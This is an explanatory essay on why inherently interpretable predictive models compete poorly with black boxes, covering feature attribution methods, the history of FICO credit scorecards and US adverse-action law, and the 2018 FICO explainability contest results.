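# Why Inherently Interpretable Models Rarely Win Adoption When Black Boxes Compete

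## Interpretable models, black boxes and the claim that one can replace the other

Interpretable models are predictive models whose form lets a person see how the inputs produce the output. Black boxes are predictive models whose workings a person cannot follow, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use both kinds to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will default or a released prisoner will be arrested again. Many of these models now come from machine learning, in which a program fits the model to records of past cases. Machine learning researchers have long disputed whether interpretable models could work as well as black boxes and, if they could, why organisations keep buying black boxes.

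### The terms

Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, give a one-line toy example of an interpretable model. It estimates the age of a house as 8 years, plus 10 if the house has fewer than three bathrooms and plus 2 if it is worth less than $400,000. Anyone can calculate the estimate, see that only four answers are possible (8, 10, 18 and 20), and object that the number of bathrooms is a poor guide to age.

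A scorecard adds up points for a person's characteristics and compares the total with a cut-off. A rule list is a short sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits determines the prediction. An additive model sums a separate curve for each input, so a reader can see the effect of age, for example, on a graph.

None of these forms guarantees that a person can follow the result, because that also depends on the model's size and on who is reading it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) points out that a compact neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree.

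In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complex to understand from those that are kept secret. A model that adds together the outputs of a thousand decision trees, each ten questions deep, is of the first kind. It has up to about a million end points, and publishing them all would not help anyone understand the total. COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk that US courts use, is of the second kind. It appears from its documentation to have a readable formula, but its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. A model can be both complex and secret, and Rudin notes that owners have a reason to make a secret formula complicated, because outsiders can reverse-engineer a short one.

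An after-the-fact explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after the model is trained. A lender might apply such a method to a model that predicts loan defaults and get the explanation that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. This describes a tendency in the model's predictions, but it may not describe how the model arrives at them.

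### What a feature attribution reports

Most after-the-fact explanations in lending and medicine are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, probably the best-known method. LIME, an older related method, generates altered versions of the case being explained, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original case.

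SHAP starts from the model's average output, then reveals the inputs of the case one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. The order usually affects the result, so SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders to get its attribution. The method comes from a 1950s result in game theory about dividing a team's winnings among its members. The average output plus the sum of the attributions always exactly equals the model's output for the case.

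*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes a small worked example in which a model assigns a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to all others. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the patient in the example has both symptoms.

- The average output is (0 + 0 + 0 + 80) / 4 = 20.
- Reveal fever first and the expected output rises from 20 to 40; then cough takes it from 40 to 80. Fever gets 20 and cough 40.
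- Reveal cough first and the shares swap: cough gets 20 and fever 40.
- Averaged over the two orders, each symptom gets 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split. The explanation therefore matches intuition and adds up to the correct total, but it omits the model's only rule, which is that both symptoms must be present. A reader who takes "cough: 30" to mean that the risk without the cough would be 50 is wrong, because it would be 0.

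A plain scorecard that starts at −40 and adds 60 points for each symptom also has an average of 20 and also gives this patient 80, and SHAP again assigns 30 to each symptom. The two models have identical explanations for this patient, but for a patient with fever alone the scorecard gives 20 and the first model gives 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, an attribution from SHAP or a similar method can be no better than a random guess at telling whether raising an input would raise the output. A positive attribution does not imply that the output would rise, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. These are mostly worst-case results, and attributions for linear models are correct, but the team also found failures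 on eight standard datasets. They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times on altered inputs to answer it. This works for a complex model that outsiders can run, but the owner of a secret model can refuse to let them run it.

Critics sometimes take this point too far. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) built a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs and examined the case where all four are 0. The tree returns 0 there, and changing the first input alone makes no difference. Yet that input gets the largest attribution of the four, 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others. Of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such inputs, about 62 per cent have at least one case where an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one (counted by case, it is about one in ten). They conclude that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed. But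 in their own tree the first input does change the answer once the fourth is 1, and SHAP averages over such cases by design. The attribution is a fair summary of how the model behaves over its whole range, but a poor guide for the person usually owed an explanation, such as a refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed her own result.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's 2019 paper is the standard statement of the case for replacing black boxes altogether. It makes claims about accuracy and explanations.

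Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must predict less accurately. She argues that when data come as a table of meaningful entries and have been properly prepared, simple and complex methods often perform about equally. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and starting again, which would have been harder with a black box.

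Rudin also offers a reason why accurate readable models might be common. Many quite different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and suggests that the larger the set is, the more likely it is to contain one that a person can read. She presents this as a conjecture, and it doesn't show how to find the readable model.

Interpretable models do not always perform as well as black boxes. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, comes close to the best black box on some tabular datasets and falls far behind on others. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), linear models rank near the bottom, well below large pre-trained models for tabular data.

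The claim about explanations is more of a logical one. If an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. So any useful explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. An explanation can also match most of a model's outputs but misdescribe how it reaches them. For example, a model might use age and criminal record but not race, while an explanation that used race reproduced most of its predictions because the three are correlated.

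An explanation can be partial and still true, so this argument does not show that "explanations must be wrong". One example, from Rudin's own appendix, is a lending model consisting of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, any one of which suffices. An applicant who meets the ground "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts" has a short and complete reason, however long the rest of the model is. But somebody had to build the model in that form, and a model that sums a thousand trees has no such ground to quote.

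Leblanc and Germain rightly insist that readable models do not answer every question by themselves. In the house example, the formula doesn't show how much bathrooms matter in practice. The 10-year adjustment applies only to houses with fewer than three, which could be half of all houses or one in a hundred. Leblanc and Germain argue for using explanation methods on interpretable models, where anybody can check the explanation against the model itself.

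### Why black boxes succeed anyway

If Rudin is right about accuracy, something else must explain the success of black boxes. She names three causes and treats money as the most serious. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers learned that a three-line rule did as well. She sees no clear business model in selling a rule that anyone can copy, and no solution except policy, for which she sketches two possible mandates. The seller also avoids most of the consequences of errors. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality readings from a proprietary model by BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why.

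Owners can also reasonably defend secrecy on the grounds that people will game a published formula. Rudin answers that people can't game a well-designed score, because the way to raise it is to become a better risk. Lipton's example suggests this is optimistic, since a borrower can improve a debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending.

Interpretable models also take more work. Training an ordinary black box means reducing error by whatever means the method allows. Training a readable one means reducing error under a constraint, for instance by minimising

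error rate + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard, because the program must search among separate combinations of rules and cannot slide smoothly towards a better answer. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train, a cost they call an "interpretability tax". The human cost is probably larger. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a point score by hand, adding and dropping variables and rounding the weights. Many organisations have no analyst trained to do this, and the popular software does little to help. Explaining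 a black box, by contrast, has become very cheap: Lundberg and colleagues reported a time of 0.08 seconds for a model of a thousand trees.

Rudin disputes the belief that black boxes find hidden patterns that a simpler model would miss. She argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve predictions, a well-made interpretable model can probably find it too, and show it. Seeing the pattern is useful because some hidden patterns are accidents. If every orange object in a set of photographs is a basketball, a classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball. It would then score well on similar photographs but mislabel a pumpkin.

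All three are Rudin's observations from building such models for hospitals, courts and utilities. She did not survey buyers, and her list covers little of what a buyer gains from a vendor, such as support, integration with existing software, or someone else to hold responsible. Evidence about those benefits has to come from the histories of particular industries.

### Tabular data and raw data

Rudin's accuracy claim covers tabular data, in which the rows and columns hold values that already mean something to a person, such as age, income or number of late payments. It does not extend to raw data such as images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so the model has to construct meaning from the arrangement of thousands of pixels. Words are a partial exception because each has its own meaning, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine.

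Interpretability means something different for images than for tabular data. It is fairly clear how to make a model of tabular data easier to read: use fewer inputs, fewer terms and simpler operations. This doesn't work for pixels, because a formula with only five pixels would be short but nobody could learn anything from it. According to Leblanc and Germain, an image model must first form concepts that people recognise, such as a cat's ears or tail, and only then can anyone ask whether it combines them simply. The accuracy comparison also changes. Rudin accepts that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought major gains on images, and that the choice of algorithm matters in such fields.

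After-the-fact explanations also get weaker on raw data. A common kind for images is the saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images. It identifies a sparrow, for example, because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, though harder to train. This is evidence that interpretable image models are possible, but it is much weaker than the evidence for tabular data.

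Credit, insurance, bedside risk scores and reoffending are mostly tabular problems, while X-rays and language are not, and a result from one kind of problem is weak evidence about the other. Whether a problem is tabular depends partly on the work people put into preparing the data. The New York project began with free-text trouble tickets, which people had to turn into meaningful columns before any simple model could do well.

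### New markets and old ones

The claim that interpretable models rarely win adoption is too strong. Scorecards and point scores are older than machine learning. Rudin traces them back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a readable but unfair score for predicting parole violation, with points for traits like being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Physicians have since developed hundreds of scoring systems and use them throughout medicine. FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, trains its credit models by logistic regression and, according to Lipton, gives interpretability as a reason.

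In these fields the transparent model was already in use when the black box arrived, so winning a new market and keeping an old one need separate explanations. Where no model is yet in use, Rudin's three reasons apply fully: a vendor with a secret to protect has money to spend on selling, a readable alternative may not exist until somebody pays to build it, and there is no track record to contradict the claim that a black box finds hidden patterns. Where a scorecard is already established, somebody has done the work of building it, staff know how to use it, and a black box has to improve on it enough to justify the trouble of replacing it.

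## Credit scorecards and the duty to give reasons for a refusal

Before scorecards, loan officers in US consumer lending read each application and made the decision, and nobody else could inspect their reasoning. Scorecards took over much of this work between the late 1950s and the 1980s, and lenders still rely on later versions of them.

### From loan officers to point totals

Loan officers often used hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), an officer could reject an applicant who failed one hurdle without checking the rest, whereas a scorecard lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Officers also differed in what they looked at, and their time was expensive when loans were small and numerous. A scorecard costs a lot to develop, but applying it to a few million cases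 costs little more than applying it to a few hundred.

Several retailers and lenders experimented with credit scoring in the 1940s and 1950s. The sociologist Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, largely credits one firm, Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO, with spreading a common form of scoring. The operations researchers Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded it in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty of the largest US consumer lenders to offer a scoring system and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. They installed the first commercial scorecards there by 1958, and two years later had a system for all 800 of American Investment's offices.

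The early scorecard was a printed sheet of cardboard. Clerks in small towns had to use it without a calculator or any knowledge of statistics. They could add but had trouble multiplying, so the firm chose a model that had them look up each answer, write down its points and sum the column. Scorecards were therefore made readable to suit the clerks' working conditions, well before any federal law required lenders to explain a refusal.

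Building a scorecard was slow manual work. Analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres and photographed the paper files of past borrowers. In California, housewives working from home coded the handwritten payment records as numbers for a few cents per file. The analysts also had to define a bad loan, because one lender might write off a borrower after a single missed payment and another only after three months without payment. A finished card cost about $32,000 to develop and applied only to the lender whose files were used to build it. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) reports that Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, ended up with 26 cards for different regions, each using about 12 factors. A Dallas banker told Congress he was amazed that the system built for his bank's credit card could not tell good borrowers from bad on another of its loan products.

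### What the law asked of lenders

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from refusing credit because of an applicant's sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave refused applicants a right to know the reasons.

Scoring was controversial at the hearings. The US Commission on Civil Rights advised in 1974 that lenders should judge each applicant individually and not use statistical findings at all. Montgomery Ward replied that no applicant is refused for a single characteristic, because each factor is only part of the total score. But a scoring guide that Household Finance had tried before 1970 gave white applicants seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four and black applicants none. Fair told senators in 1978 that lenders should be free to score race if it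 helped predict repayment. Congress banned the use of race but not scoring, and left lenders free to choose their own method.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the duty to give reasons in detail. A lender that takes "adverse action", for example by refusing a loan or cutting an existing credit limit, must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation for most lenders, explains what counts as a proper reason in its official commentary. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason for the refusal,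 the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see why her car is relevant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

Regulation B also defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) set four conditions:

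- The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- The purpose of the system is to evaluate applicants in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts.
- The developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions deteriorate.

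None of these four conditions requires that a person be able to understand the system, so a neural network could meet them all. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the standard is used only to decide whether a system may take the applicant's age into account. A lender may legally use a scoring system that fails the standard, but the regulation then classes it as "judgmental", together with the opinions of loan officers. Lenders may also buy a qualifying system, as long as they check it against their own borrowers once they have enough of them.

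The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also requires a lender to say when it relied on outside information, such as a credit report, to refuse credit. The lender must now also disclose any credit score it used in the refusal and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons for the decision itself, and according to the CFPB commentary, a lender does not meet that requirement just by disclosing the factors behind the score.

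### From points to reasons

Suppose that a lender uses the following invented scorecard and accepts anyone with at least 130 points.

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Last missed payment | within a year 10; one to two years ago 25; more than two years ago 40; never 60 |
| Share of card limits in use | above 90% 10; 50–90% 30; below 50% 55 |
| Length of credit history | under 3 years 15; 3–8 years 30; over 8 years 45 |
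| Credit applications in the past six months | four or more 10; one to three 25; none 40 |

An applicant missed a payment 15 months ago, uses 70 per cent of her card limits, has a two-year credit history and has applied for credit twice in the past six months. Her total is 25 + 30 + 15 + 25 = 95, so the lender refuses her.

To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with an average. The CFPB commentary describes two ways of doing this, one using the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the cut-off and the other using the average for all applicants.

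| Characteristic | Her points | Average near cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last missed payment | 25 | 42 | 17 | 48 | 23 |
| Card limits in use | 30 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 31 | 16 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 134 | 39 | 157 | 62 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "delinquency" and "length of credit history". The second also produces "delinquency", but its other reason is the share of her card limits in use. Both notices are accurate, and under the commentary the lender may use either method or any other that gives substantially similar results.

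The second method is feature attribution, such as SHAP. Because a scorecard adds up points, SHAP would give the same shortfalls with a minus sign, provided that the calculation treats the inputs as independent. The interactions that made the fever-and-cough example misleading cannot arise here, because the points for one characteristic do not depend on any other.

Even so, correct reasons may be poor advice. Suppose the applicant receives the first notice and tries again after a year, still using 70 per cent of her card limits and applying for credit elsewhere about twice every six months. Her missed payment is now more than two years old and her history has reached three years. Each change earns her 15 points, and the lender refuses her again at 125. If she had instead brought her card balances below half of her limits and made no applications for six months, she would have gained 40 points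 and passed with 135. The first method ranks those two characteristics last. Anyone with the scorecard could work this out in a minute, but the notice doesn't contain enough information to do it.

### Readable to the owner, secret from everyone else

The lender in this example has told the applicant why it refused her without revealing the points, the ranges or the cut-off, which the law gives her no right to see. Such a scorecard is an interpretable model for its owner but a black box for everyone else, because its details are kept secret. Montgomery Ward explained to Congress at length how scoring works, but told the committee that much of its statistical information was proprietary.

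This secrecy allowed Fair Isaac to make money from simple formulas. The firm got round Rudin's problem of the easily copied rule in two ways. Clerks all over the country had its early cards, so the cards can't have been very secret, but a rival lender had little use for a card fitted to someone else's customers. Around 1980 the firm began to build cards from the records of credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing histories. It first sold these as custom products too, then produced general versions, installed them on the bureaus' computers and charged for their use. By the end of the decade lenders could buy individual scores without ever handling the scorecard. Poon estimates that the firm's revenue grew from about $50 million in 1991 to over $250 million in 1999, and attributes most of the growth to this product.

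The bureaus were reluctant partners. One of them, TRW, tried to pull out of the contract at the last minute but returned after lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere. By 1991 Fair Isaac had a scorecard running at each of the three national bureaus. The three formulas differed because the bureaus kept different data, but Fair Isaac scaled them so that a given score meant the same risk at all three.

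For years borrowers could not see their own scores. Mortgage brokers began to blame the FICO score when lenders turned their clients down, and in 2000 California passed a law requiring disclosure. Also facing possible federal rules, Fair Isaac opened a website where people could pay to see their scores, and advertised it during the Super Bowl in January 2003. The company also publishes the rough importance of each kind of information, though not in enough detail for a competitor to rebuild the score: about 35 per cent for payment history, 30 per cent for debts, 15 per cent for length of credit history, and 10 per cent each for new credit and types of credit.

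### What honest reasons give away

A true reason for a refusal reveals something about the model, and a patient person trying to copy the model could collect many such reasons. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) studies a copier who sends made-up applications to a lender, records the decisions and reasons, and trains an imitation on them. If the lender gives the reason "income below 5,000", the copier learns that it refuses everyone with such an income, whereas a refusal without a reason reveals only the decision on one applicant.

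They work with models made of refusal rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant, like the lending model in Rudin's appendix. Scorecards can be converted into this form. On the card above, for example, someone who missed a payment within the past year and uses more than 90 per cent of their limits can reach at most 105 points, so those two facts together form one refusal rule.

Their method, Faithful Defense, adds true but unnecessary conditions to the rule before showing it to the applicant. If the rule is "income below 5,000" and the applicant is 19, the lender might say "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". Every applicant who fits this description would be refused. But if 400 people in the lender's records have incomes that low and only 30 of them are 20 or under, the copier learns the outcome of only 30 of those cases. The program searches for the extra conditions that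 exclude the most people, within a maximum explanation length set by the lender. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the program repeats it and reveals nothing more.

Zhong and colleagues justify the padding by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The padded reason would then be one of the model's own rules.

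They tested the method on three credit datasets of 10,459, 1,000 and 480 cases, the largest of which came from a 2018 FICO contest. Each simulated copier could make 2,000 queries. In all three datasets, the padded reasons revealed fewer of the refused cases than the bare rules or rules with random padding did. On the two larger datasets, the copier's imitation was usually also less accurate, and sometimes hardly better than if the lender had given no reasons. The benefit was less clear on the smallest. When the team applied explanations from LIME as if they were rules, they refused between 3 and 20 per cent of the people the model would have accepted, while the padded rules refused none of them.

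The protection is only partial, since a copier with enough queries can imitate a model from its decisions alone. The method also makes the reasons less useful to the applicant. The 19-year-old might conclude that she should apply again at 21, but if her income were the same, the lender would refuse her again. Zhong and colleagues say they do not aim to tell people how to get a different result, which they argue the law does not require and which would expose the model further.

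A US lender probably could not use the method as it stands. Under the CFPB commentary, reasons must relate only to factors actually scored, and the lender's model in this example does not use age. A regulator might not accept the defence that the lender could have written an equivalent model that used it. US lenders probably also need the method less than the tests suggest. The simulated lender reveals complete rules with their thresholds, whereas a real one can write only "income". A real copier would also need applicants with credit files that match the made-up answers. Zhong and colleagues argue that fear of copying may push companies towards black boxes, but they offer no evidence that it has, and Fair Isaac's record suggests that the danger was manageable in lending.

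### Why the scorecard lasted

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act helped to spread scoring. In 1976 the trade magazine *Banking* told banks that had many consumer loans but did not yet use point scoring to start "fast, and well". Robert Sanderson, who had joined Fair Isaac by 1970, told Poon that the Act was a real benefit to the company because it pushed hesitant lenders into scoring, which let them show that they treated applicants consistently. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring systems, although Fair said that lenders made only 20 to 30 per cent of all credit decisions with them in 1978.

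But although consistency is a reason to prefer a fixed formula to a loan officer, a complicated formula is as consistent as a simple one. Only the legal duty to give reasons could have favoured readable models in particular. The duty applies to every kind of model, as the CFPB has since stressed, and a lender using a scorecard can meet it with a few subtractions. This made scorecards convenient, but the law did not require them. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Regulation B prescribes no mathematical technique for finding the reasons.

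The need for simple arithmetic helps explain why lenders adopted scorecards, but it is a weaker explanation for why they kept them. Clerks at first needed a sum they could do by hand. In the 1980s the scorecards moved into software that could multiply as easily as add, yet lenders kept the points.

A stronger explanation is that complicated models had little to add. The Federal Reserve Board reports that a typical scoring model uses only eight to fifteen characteristics, partly because the facts in a credit file overlap so much that further ones contribute little. FICO has looked for gains from machine learning and found only small ones. In *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*, Fahner says his colleagues at FICO had hoped for a bigger improvement. He attributes the small gains to how much the existing score already captures, since it sorts people into groups and uses a different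 scorecard for each. FICO has a commercial reason to defend its existing score, though it could also have profited from selling a much better one.

Fahner also describes a test in which his team simulated about ten million consumers paying off 90 per cent of their card balances. With FICO 9, then the newest version, nobody's score fell. With boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, 9 per cent of people lost a few points for reducing their debts. Fahner thought the trees might be slightly more accurate but rejected them because the result would confuse consumers, bankers and regulators. His test counts only against unconstrained trees, because developers can force a complex model to respond in one direction to each input, as the 2021 review points out.

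Lenders and investors also wanted a common score. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended FICO scores for the mortgages they bought, and by 2007 FICO estimated that its scores were used in more than 75 per cent of new mortgages. A lender that switched to a private model would have had a score that meant nothing to the buyers of its loans. An analyst at Citibank told Poon that the score had changed very little from its original concepts because "bankers hate change". This helps explain why FICO kept its market, but it explains less well why its formula stayed interpretable, because lenders see only the number and FICO could have put a more complex formula behind the same scale.

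The Act probably did more to replace loan officers with scorecards than to protect scorecards from later rivals. FICO also sells scores in more than 25 countries, most of them outside the reach of US law, though many have their own credit rules. The additive form seems to have lasted mainly because the alternatives predicted only slightly better, and the duty to give reasons made switching harder because a lender that wanted a more complex model had to find another way to produce the reasons for the notice.

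## The 2018 FICO contest and the size of the accuracy gap

FICO's finding that machine learning added little came from its own tests on private data, so outsiders could not check it. In December 2017 the company released some of its data and invited anyone to build a model with it. This contest, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, is probably the best-known test of whether credit decisions need a black box.

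### What FICO asked for

FICO ran the contest with Google and five universities. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* described it at the time as a call for a more transparent algorithm. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes. Each record had 23 inputs from a credit report, such as months since the last missed payment. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the first two years. About half did, far more than a lender would normally tolerate, so FICO had probably selected people who already looked risky.

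The organisers seem to have expected black boxes without requiring them. Rudin, who entered with a team centred on Duke University, remembers the instructions as stricter than they were. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, she says that the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it, because they did not believe that an accurate interpretable model was possible. The abstract of *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, an article she wrote with Joanna Radin, says that one team "did not follow the rules" and sent in an interpretable model. But the official description, which OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) reproduces, asks for models with "both high accuracy and explainability" and for written explanations of how the trained model works. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for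 Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the team's own entry paper, says that the guidelines asked for explanations but did not necessarily ask for a model that people could read as a whole.

### How the Duke model works

The Duke model is a scorecard with a second layer on top. It calculates an applicant's risk in four steps.

1. It cuts each numerical input into ranges. During training, a program chooses the cut-offs that best separate people who defaulted from people who repaid. One input is the "external risk estimate", a summary of other risk markers on which a higher number is better. Its cut-offs are 64, 71, 76 and 81.
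2. It adds risk points for each cut-off that the applicant falls below. On the external risk estimate these are 0.782 for being below 64, 0.748 for 71, 0.595 for 76 and 0.768 for 81, and everyone with a known value also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four and gets 1.799 points. One with an estimate of 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.269.
3. It groups the 23 inputs into ten subscales of one to four related inputs each. Three inputs about the age of the applicant's accounts form one subscale, for example. The model adds up the points within a subscale and converts the total into a probability of default based on those inputs alone. For the applicant with 1.799 points, the external risk estimate gives a probability of 81.9 per cent.
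4. It multiplies each of the ten probabilities by a weight, adds them up, and converts the result into the final risk.

In symbols, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) as the function that turns any number into a probability,

r_k = σ(b_k + points on subscale k)

risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀).

The b terms are constants and the α terms are the weights. FICO required the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain inputs change. The Duke team met this requirement by forbidding negative points for those cut-offs and negative weights for the subscales, so a worse external risk estimate can never lower the predicted risk. This rules out the problem Fahner found with unconstrained boosted trees, in which some people lost points for paying off debt.

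The entry included an interactive display in which a user could open any subscale and see the arithmetic. One demonstration applicant had a final risk of 95.2 per cent, and the largest contributions came from the subscales for delinquency (1.973) and age of accounts (1.947). For another applicant, the display also showed that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate was 63 or less and who were using at least 73 per cent of their revolving credit.

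The model is less transparent than it looks because one of its inputs, the external risk estimate, is itself a kind of credit score, and the contest data contain no formula for it. A reader can see exactly how many points the estimate adds but not why an applicant's estimate is 33.

### Results and prizes

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the Duke team compared its model with many others. They divided the data into ten parts, tested each model on each part in turn after training it on the other nine, and averaged the ten results. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

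| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, two layers | cut into ranges | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Duke, one layer | cut into ranges | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | cut into ranges | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | cut into ranges | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Small neural network | cut into ranges | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | original | 69.9% | 0.771 |
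| IBM's rules | – | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The first five models are practically equal in accuracy, since the AUC of each typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across parts of the data. The one-layer version, which is just a large scorecard, came within 0.001 of the full model, so the second layer added almost nothing to accuracy. Dividing the inputs into ranges mattered much more, which supports Rudin's view that preparing the data well matters more than the choice of algorithm.

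The comparison, which the Duke team ran itself, may slightly favor the interpretable models. Boosted trees choose their own cut-offs, so they should gain little from inputs already cut into ranges. They gained 0.018, which suggests that the team could have tuned them better on the original data.

The AUC reported for IBM's entry is almost certainly wrong. IBM's rules give only a yes or a no, and the AUC of such a model is the average of the shares of defaulters and good borrowers it classifies correctly. Because the two groups are nearly equal in size here, this average can differ from the accuracy by only about two percentage points. A rule with 71.1 per cent accuracy must therefore have an AUC of at least 0.69. That is still well below 0.806, because a yes-or-no rule cannot rank applicants within the accepted group or within the refused group.

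IBM won first prize with these rules. FICO's published account of the scoring, in FICO's announcement of the winners, says that it considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. Such a test favours short explanations, and IBM's were very short. AI Explainability 360, IBM's software toolkit, includes a simplified version of the method that produced just two rules on the contest data:

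- Predict default if the external risk estimate is 75 or less and the applicant has had 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts.
- Predict default if the estimate is 72 or less and the applicant has had more than 17.

These two rules were right 69.7 per cent of the time, and the full method nearly 72 per cent. So an interpretable model won the contest, and the story that one team broke the rules by submitting one is misleading. Second place went to undergraduates from New York University, who competed mostly against professional groups, industry laboratories and doctoral candidates, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*.

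FICO gave the Duke team a separate recognition award because its fully transparent model and interactive display went beyond what the contest asked for. The Duke team later criticised IBM's rules for ignoring most of an applicant's credit history and for giving loan officers no probability of default. IBM's toolkit includes a second method that partly addresses these criticisms by adding up 36 weighted terms drawn from 14 of the inputs. It reached 72.6 per cent accuracy and beat the neural network IBM trained on the same data.

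### What lenders did with the design

In its 2021 paper, the Duke team names no lender that had adopted its model. The team presents the design as a tool for a future in which lending models are no longer secret, and notes that the credit bureau Equifax and the bank Wells Fargo had developed explainable models but kept them proprietary. Chen and colleagues had doubted from the start that FICO would want to release a fully readable model, since it might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". They wrote that they had perhaps responded more to the needs of FICO's customers than to FICO's own.

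Lenders also had little to gain from the team's design. Most already used scorecards, and the team's results show that a good scorecard performs as well as the design. FICO drew a similar lesson from its research. It named the speed of building predictive models as the biggest benefit of machine learning, and recommended that experts use it to build better scorecards. It gave no figure for any gain in accuracy.

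### Larger benchmarks

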